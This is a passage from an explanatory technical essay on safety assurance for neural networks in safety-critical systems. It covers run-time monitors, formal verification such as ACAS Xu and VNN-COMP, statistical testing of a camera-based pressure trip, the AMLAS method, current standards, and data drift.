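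The protections must also stay independent of the network, which must not be able to reset the trip or change its threshold. If the network makes the trip act every few weeks, an operator could be tempted to bypass the trip.

### Run-time assurance

The trip is a simple form of run-time assurance, in which an independent monitor checks a complex controller and overrides it before it breaks a safety limit. Engineers like this approach because they can verify a small, conventional monitor by ordinary methods. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying an autonomous controller by traditional methods might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

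They describe three designs. A switching monitor takes over with a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control to the network. A latched monitor keeps control for longer, until the system meets some stated condition. The vessel's trip belongs in this group if it stays off until a technician resets it. A filtering monitor makes the smallest change to the network's command that will keep the system safe. In mathematical terms, if the network asks for *u*<sub>des</sub>, the filter chooses the command *u* that minimises

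(*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

among all the commands that satisfy the safety constraints.

Suppose that the vessel's designers add such a filter, with its own sensor and a limit of 9.5 bar, to act before the trip does. If *P* is the pressure in bar, the filter allows the pressure to rise by no more than

(9.5 − *P*) / 3 bar per minute

At 8 bar the filter lets the pressure rise by up to 0.5 bar a minute, which is as fast as the heater can raise it, so the filter changes nothing. At 8.75 bar it allows 0.25 bar a minute, and at 9.5 bar it allows no rise. If the network commands a rise of 0.1 bar a minute at 8.75 bar, the filter passes the command unchanged. The pressure can approach 9.5 bar but never pass it, whatever the network commands, and engineers can prove this without knowing anything about the network.

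The proof assumes that the filter can control the rate of rise immediately, but the heater stores heat, so the pressure may keep rising after the filter cuts the power. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum safe distance from another but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor must therefore keep the system out of any state from which it cannot recover, even if that state is within the limit. For the vessel, the monitor must account for the heater's temperature as well as the pressure.

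If the filter stopped nine out of ten of the network's dangerous commands, the trip would have to act only 0.1 times a year for a network that failed once a year. The rupture frequency would fall back to 4.4 in a million, even with the single-channel trip. Designers could claim this benefit only if the filter and the trip were independent.

The proposed flight test also has several layers of protection. A filter would keep the network's aircraft away from the lead aircraft and inside a set area. The aircraft would be a modified F-16 or a Learjet, both of which have separate safety trips that disconnect the experimental controls and restore normal handling. The safety pilot would be the last protection, and the trips would give the pilot room to recover by confining the test to a small part of what the aircraft can do.

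### When a monitor cannot help

A monitor needs a safe state to put the system in. The vessel can cool down. A car on a motorway is harder to make safe, because the vehicle behind may hit it if it stops in its lane. Moving to the hard shoulder would be better, but the monitor would have to find the shoulder and judge the traffic, so it would need many of the abilities it was supposed to supervise. McDermid and colleagues add that handing control back to a person may be impracticable or unethical. For example, a passenger who has just woken up is badly placed to take over the driving.

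Some monitors also have to detect the same things as the network. A pressure sensor can trigger the trip when the vessel is in danger, but no comparable instrument detects pedestrians. Suppose that the network misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and that a monitor with its own sensors misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If the monitor instead takes its list of pedestrians from the network, it will miss everyone the network misses, so both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The shared pressure sensor caused the same problem in the vessel.

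A monitor could instead use radar to brake for any solid object ahead, without having to recognise it as a person. This would help with the pedestrian in dark clothing, but it would also make the car brake for harmless objects, and sudden braking is itself dangerous. A second camera would not be fully independent of the first, because the conditions that hide someone from one camera tend to hide them from another.

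The removed lane marking is even harder to protect against. Smith and colleagues set out an argument in which the system blocks any accurate but hazardous output that crosses a safety threshold, on the stated assumption that it can detect the crossing. A monitor that checked the car's distance from the line would not detect the hazard, because the distance is correct. It would need another source of information, such as an up-to-date map or the positions of nearby cars.

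Run-time assurance works best when a simple instrument can measure how close the system is to a hazard, as with pressure, altitude or the distance between two aircraft. Otherwise, much of the safety case has to depend on the network itself.

### General-purpose AI models

Premise 1 is much harder to support for a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The same model can answer medical questions, write software and operate other programs, so analysts cannot list its functions and ask what happens if each goes wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius suggests that STPA could reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

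*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to such models and lists eight hazards. One is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities. Analysts can investigate this mismatch without predicting every use. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that it remains unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. They also criticise safety cases that rely on tests at deployment instead of on controlling hazards throughout a model's life.

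OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's own experience shows that a list of hazards can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' limited use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

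## Showing that a neural network meets its safety requirement

If no independent monitor can catch a network's mistakes, the safety case has to show that the network itself meets its safety requirement (premise 5) and will keep meeting it in service (premise 6). Suppose, for example, that the heated vessel's trip uses a camera and a neural network in place of an electronic pressure sensor. The camera photographs a dial gauge, the network works out the pressure from each picture, and a few lines of ordinary code cut the heat when the reading reaches 10 bar.

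### Why the usual evidence does not transfer

The checks on the hand-written trip all started from a specification. Engineers can specify the camera trip precisely in terms of pressure, but the network receives a picture. A high-definition picture has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, over 6 million numbers in all. Nobody can write down which combinations of those numbers show a needle at 10 bar through condensation at dusk.

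The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is harder still because its wording is unclear. It may or may not cover someone on a scooter or a person's reflection in a shop window. The National Academies point out that it is unclear how engineers would formally state that a picture contains a car.

Developers therefore use examples in place of a specification. According to the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a model is only as good as the information behind it, and it will be wrong if the training data leave out important cases. Some will always be missing, because nobody can record every situation. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly between its examples, much as a smooth curve passes between plotted points, and some kinds of network do not do this reliably.

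The traceability record is also less specific. It led from the hazard to 13 lines of code for the hand-written trip, but it leads only as far as a collection of pictures for the camera trip. If the developers add pictures of a misted dial to deal with condensation, the network may also handle glare differently, because training adjusts all its numbers together. ISO/IEC (2024) contrasts this with ordinary software, where designers usually keep mitigations from interfering with each other and can test each one separately.

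Code review does not help much either, because the network is a long table of weights, such as 0.0173 and −0.2241, with no line that deals with needles or condensation.

Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. The short program that runs the network multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero and repeats this for the next layer. A single picture will run every line. It will also cover both outcomes of the main decision, whether a sum is negative, because some of the thousands of sums will be negative and others will not. A network with random weights would achieve the same coverage, even though it could not read a gauge.

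### Proving limits on the output

Formal verification can prove some statements about a neural network's outputs for every input in a stated range. The usual technique, reachability analysis, takes that range and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output.

A toy network with two neurons can illustrate this. It sets the vessel's heater power, as a percentage, from the pressure *P*:

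*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 10 − *P*)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 9.5 − *P*)

power = 40*h*<sub>1</sub> − 40*h*<sub>2</sub>

The requirement is that the power must never exceed 30% between 9 and 10 bar. The analysis goes like this:

1. If *P* is between 9 and 10, then *h*<sub>1</sub> is between 0 and 1, and *h*<sub>2</sub> is between 0 and 0.5.
2. The power would be greatest with *h*<sub>1</sub> at its highest and *h*<sub>2</sub> at its lowest, which gives an upper limit of 40%. This does not prove the requirement.
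3. The limit is too loose, because *h*<sub>1</sub> reaches 1 only at 9 bar, where *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0.5. The tool therefore splits the pressure range into quarters and repeats the calculation for each.
4. The four upper limits are 30%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the requirement holds everywhere in the range.

The true maximum is 20%. Loose limits never make an unsafe network look safe, but they can fail to settle whether a network is safe, and every further split takes time. Verification tools also split on whether each neuron's output is zero or positive. A network with 300 such neurons has 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, patterns of zero and positive outputs, so a tool has to rule out enormous groups of them at once.

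### ACAS Xu and larger networks

The standard historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right, either weakly or strongly. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes.

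Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. Six layers of 50 neurons follow, then five outputs. The number of weights and other adjustable values is

(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305

In 2017 a team at Stanford used a tool called Reluplex to check properties of these networks. One property was that the network must not advise continuing on course when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The team proved several such properties and found inputs for which the networks violated others.

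ACAS Xu suits this method unusually well. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so engineers can state a property in terms of distance and speed, and the original table shows what the advice should be. But showing that the aircraft will stay clear over the next minute requires a proof about the network, the aircraft's motion and the other aircraft together, not just a proof about one piece of advice.

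Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest between verification tools. The networks in it varied widely:

| Network's task | Adjustable numbers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a simulated quadcopter stable | 275 | 6 |
| Advise on avoiding a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classify small pictures with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
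| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Classify small pictures with a more conventional network | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classify photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The tools attempted networks of these sizes, but a tool could run out of time on any question. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. In some questions about VGGNet16, only a single pixel could change, which is far easier to analyse than a change to all 150,528 input values.

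The two transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, show how far verification is from handling systems in everyday use. They were deliberately given fewer layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. Proving that such a network gives stable answers would be of little use if many of those answers were wrong.

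The contest ranked 13 tools in 2026, up from 7 in 2025. It again included ACAS Xu, VGGNet16 and the small transformers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem".

### What the proofs leave out

For pictures, the usual property is local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when each colour value in a particular picture changes by no more than a small amount. In the transformer tests, that amount was 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale and too small for most people to see. Condensation on the vessel's dial would change many of the values by much more. The proof also covers only existing pictures and versions of them that differ by no more than the chosen amount.

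The National Academies conclude that such methods cover only very narrow classes of change and do not scale to large, deep networks. Networks can be fragile even within these classes. On RobustBench, a well-established test of resistance to deliberately altered images, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70%.

Another benchmark in the contest is an attempt to state the property in more useful terms. A second network generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, which are the vehicle's distance and four values that vary the surroundings. The network under test then estimates the distance from that image. The tool analyses the two networks as one and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance.

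The same method could draw the vessel's dial at any pressure and under any lighting, so the proof could be about pressure in bars instead of pixel values. But the proof would cover only the pictures that the second network can draw, so it would not apply to a misted dial if that network never draws condensation.

Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its results. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation, and both could in principle count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026, with a fixed version of the software that runs the networks, but they accept that borderline cases can still depend on details of the calculation. Developers could allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than the safety case needs.

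Verification tools can also be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A safety case that relies on a verification tool needs evidence about that tool, just as the proof for the hand-written trip needed evidence about the compiler.

### Testing the camera trip

Statistical testing does not require anyone to understand the network. The trip's highest acceptable PFD is 0.005, so the engineers need 919 independent demands without a failure to be 99% confident of meeting it. Hand-written software needs the same number. As before, this figure excludes the hardware, and including it would raise the number to about 7,700 for the single-channel trip.

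Suitable demands are much harder to produce, though. A simulated electrical signal was enough to test the hand-written trip, but testing the camera trip requires pictures of the real dial in the real room, with its dust, reflections and changing light. Genuine demands come once in ten years, so waiting for 919 of them would take over 9,000 years. The engineers could instead disconnect the gauge from the vessel and push the needle past 10 bar with a hand pump. At ten tests a day, this would take 92 days, so tests run over a summer would not cover winter conditions.

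The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 919 in about a minute and a half, but they are nearly identical and amount to one demand. Spreading the tests out may not be enough. Suppose the engineers run 46 tests on each of 20 days, and each day's light determines whether the network works that day. They then have 20 independent results instead of 920. Twenty successful days give 99% confidence only that the network fails on fewer than about 21% of days.

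A change in the lighting can invalidate even a perfect set of tests. Suppose the network misses one demand in five when low sun falls on the glass, and never fails otherwise. If the sun is on the glass during 1% of demands, the PFD is

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

This is within the limit. Someone then cuts down a tree outside the window, and the share rises to 10%:

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The PFD is now four times the limit, although the network has not changed. The original tests no longer represent the conditions in which the trip has to work.

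Averages can hide this kind of weakness before the trip enters service. Networks often become more accurate in common situations at the expense of accuracy in rare ones, so the National Academies recommend setting and measuring performance separately for each scenario. If the engineers divide the lighting and weather into 12 conditions and want the same evidence for each, they need about 11,000 tests in total.

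Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the developers made several attempts. A network with a PFD of exactly 0.005 has about a 1% chance of passing all 919 demands by luck. If the developers train ten such networks, put each through its own test and keep any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. Repeatedly adjusting one network to pass on the same pictures is worse, because the network can end up fitted to those pictures. The National Academies therefore want a separate team to specify and collect the test data.

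Networks can also learn to rely on irrelevant features of their training examples. The National Academies describe one that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Similarly, if the hand pump's hose is visible in every high-pressure training picture, the camera trip's network might respond to the hose instead of the needle. It would then pass all 919 staged tests, because the hose is visible in those too, but fail on the first real demand. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by hiding the hose or changing the background and checking whether the reading changes.

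As a further safeguard, the network can report its confidence in each reading, so that the trip can cut the heat when confidence is low. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that readings with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Like the rest of the testing, calibration depends on the assumption that the pictures in service resemble those in the tests.

### AMLAS and evidence about development

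Proofs and tests examine the finished network. Developers can also give evidence of how they chose the data, trained the network and installed it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, organise this evidence into a six-stage method called AMLAS, which starts from the system's safety requirements. For the camera trip, the stages might produce this:

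| Stage | Work on the camera trip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the scope | Establish that a low reading could let the vessel rupture | Hazard log; description of the room, camera and dial |
| 2. Set requirements for the network | Require readings within 0.3 bar in stated lighting, and lower the trip's threshold to 9.7 bar to allow for the error | Review comparing these figures with "cut the heat at 10 bar" |
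| 3. Manage the data | Photograph the dial across all relevant pressures and conditions, with separate sets for training and testing | Records of how staff took and labelled the pictures |
| 4. Train the network | Penalise low readings more heavily than high ones | Record of the designs the team tried and why it chose one |
| 5. Verify the network | Run tests on new pictures, and prove robustness where possible | Results for each condition |
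| 6. Deploy the network | Fix the camera in place and try the whole trip in the plant room | Trial results; monitoring plan |

The second stage matters most, because a network can fully meet a badly chosen requirement and still be unsafe. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car's network that finds and reads road signs. It could miss a stop sign, confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60 mph one, or read a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place. The last error could make the car stop on a motorway because of a sign meant for traffic on the exit road. A requirement for "98% accuracy" would give all these errors equal weight, along with many harmless ones.

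AMLAS supplies a GSN argument template for each stage, and the developers fill it in with details of their system. When something fails at one stage, the team goes back to earlier ones. For example, if the network misreads the dial in glare, the team might tighten the requirement in stage 2 and collect more pictures in stage 3.

ISO/IEC gives a similar set of checks that connect the data to the hazard analysis, which a single accuracy figure does not do. The data must include examples of each dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis, and the test examples must cover all reasonable variations of that scenario. There must be enough examples, with enough variety. The network's results must stay stable across inputs that a person would treat as the same situation.

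Good data do not guarantee a good network, as ISO/IEC acknowledges, because training can still fail to produce the intended behaviour. The critics' objection to SILs also applies here, because nobody has measured how much each of these steps reduces the failure rate. Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but they developed the method themselves. AMLAS is also mainly for networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues do not primarily address large language models.

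### Current standards for cars and aircraft

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) takes a similar approach for cars. It covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, designs that limit the effect of failures, development tools, testing, and the evidence for arguing that the whole system is safe. It complements the older road-vehicle standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

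UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, in which developers document their design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations. Like British offshore operators, they choose their own methods and must justify the choice.

In aviation, EASA issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or shares tasks with them under human oversight. The guidance adds "learning assurance" to the usual development process, with steps for managing data, training a model and verifying it. The FAA's roadmap, published the same year, sets out principles and priorities more than detailed methods.

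Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied one of the contest's benchmarks, a set of networks that predict a part's remaining life from its sensor readings. Engineers can use verification to check that a small sensor error does not change the prediction too much, that the prediction moves in the right direction as certain readings rise, and that it stays within an expected range for given readings. Such properties are much easier to write down for sensor readings than for pictures.

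### Software classes in IEC 61508

ISO/IEC's 2024 report sorts AI technology into three classes, according to how far known safety methods apply to it:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a suitable set of additional methods.

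Parts of the same system can belong to different classes. The ordinary code that does a network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. The class depends on the available methods as well as the technology, so progress in verification could move a network from class III to class II.

The report separately grades what the AI is used for. The camera trip is at level A1 because the network is used in an automatic safety decision. The vessel's learned controller is at level C because it is outside the safety function but affects how often the trip has to act. ISO/IEC suggests redesigning some systems to move the AI from level A1 to level C. For the vessel, that would mean fitting a conventional pressure sensor to the trip and using the network only in the controller.

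The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these ideas under the name "software technology classes". IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 applied the standard to class I software and, with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. The draft did not cover class III software, although it allowed SILs for the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore sell a SIL 2 computer for running neural networks, but the SIL would not apply to the networks.

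The draft of Part 3, on software, was less clear. Its scope listed classes II and III after class I without stating the same condition, and only a note referred to TS 22440. According to IEC's summary, the new edition clarifies the scope on artificial intelligence and refers to external guidance, but the summary does not show whether the final text keeps the draft's treatment of each class.

TS 22440 is still in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for using AI inside safety functions, protecting AI-controlled systems by conventional means, and using AI to develop safety functions. The comment period on a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. Until both documents are final, a developer with a class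 II network has no settled requirements to follow.

### Is the argument as strong?

Supporters of these methods can argue that the result is comparable to a conventional safety case. AMLAS links a hazard to a requirement and the requirement to evidence, as the hand-written trip's record does. Conventional evidence also has serious gaps. Nobody has shown that SIL methods achieve the failure rates attached to them, and the software at Warsaw met a specification that was wrong. If the camera trip passes 919 independent demands in realistic conditions, the statistical evidence for it is as good as for a hand-written trip with the same test results.

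The National Academies find that today's machine learning components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because their statistical basis gives too little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee the same performance in every condition. They call for redesigning these components so that verified levels of accuracy hold in all the conditions in which the system operates.

The second view is more convincing for networks that interpret pictures. A hand-written program can have a specification, a review, a proof and tests, and one of these may reveal a mistake in another. Most of the evidence for the camera trip depends on one assumption, that the collected pictures resemble those the network will receive in service. If that assumption is false, the data checks, test results and calibration can all be wrong together, much as one faulty gauge disabled several of the vessel's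 protections. The difference from a hand-written program is much smaller for a network like ACAS Xu, which has a few physical inputs and a table to check against.

Whether testing can provide enough evidence also depends on the required failure rate. A camera trip needs a PFD of 0.005, which realistic testing might demonstrate. Testing cannot show that an aircraft function meets a requirement to fail at most once in a billion hours, whether or not it contains a network, but for a conventional program there is other evidence.

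### Drift and retraining

Premise 6 is harder to maintain for a network because small changes in its surroundings can have large effects. ISO/IEC distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change (for example, because dust builds up on the camera's lens), from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes.

A new gauge could cause concept drift in the vessel's trip. Suppose the old dial runs from 0 to 16 bar and a technician replaces it with one that runs from 0 to 25. At 10 bar, the old needle is 62.5% of the way round. If the network has learned to judge pressure from the needle's angle, it will report 10 bar when the new needle reaches the same position, which is at

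0.625 × 25 = 15.6 bar

The trip would then act well above the vessel's limit of 12 bar. A person would read the numbers on the new dial without thinking about it, so the technician may not realise that changing the gauge has changed the trip.

The mix of situations can also change, even when each situation is familiar. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install at another hospital with very different patients. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

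Simple instruments can detect some of these changes. A light meter could cut the heat whenever the plant room is darker or brighter than in the tests. The owner could also compare the network's readings with the controller's pressure sensor every day, since a growing difference would mean one of them had drifted. This comparison would reveal the new gauge at once, because the network would read about 5 bar when the sensor read 8.

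Detecting unfamiliar conditions from the pictures themselves is less reliable. A network learns mainly the features it needs for its task, so it may be unable to detect changes in anything else. The National Academies add that developers cannot check before deployment whether their unfamiliar test examples are typical of those that will appear later.

An owner who finds a problem will naturally want to retrain the network with new pictures. Retraining is unavoidable for a system on public roads, because new kinds of vehicle and road layout keep appearing. The National Academies say such systems need to keep detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining. An engineer who changes one line of the hand-written trip can use the traceability record to find the tests to repeat. But retraining may change the camera trip's behaviour in any condition, so the engineers have to repeat every test.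 That takes 92 days at ten tests a day, so if the owner retrained the network every month, the engineers could not finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

A network that keeps learning while it runs is even harder to justify because, as ISO/IEC warns, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. In the report's example scheme, the network may learn only before it enters service, unless it is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. The vessel's owner could follow the same rule by fixing the network's weights, treating a new lamp, gauge or camera as a change that needs approval, and keeping the old version in service until its replacement has passed every test. If the old version is unsafe in the new conditions, the owner has to stop heating the vessel or fit a conventional sensor in the meantime.
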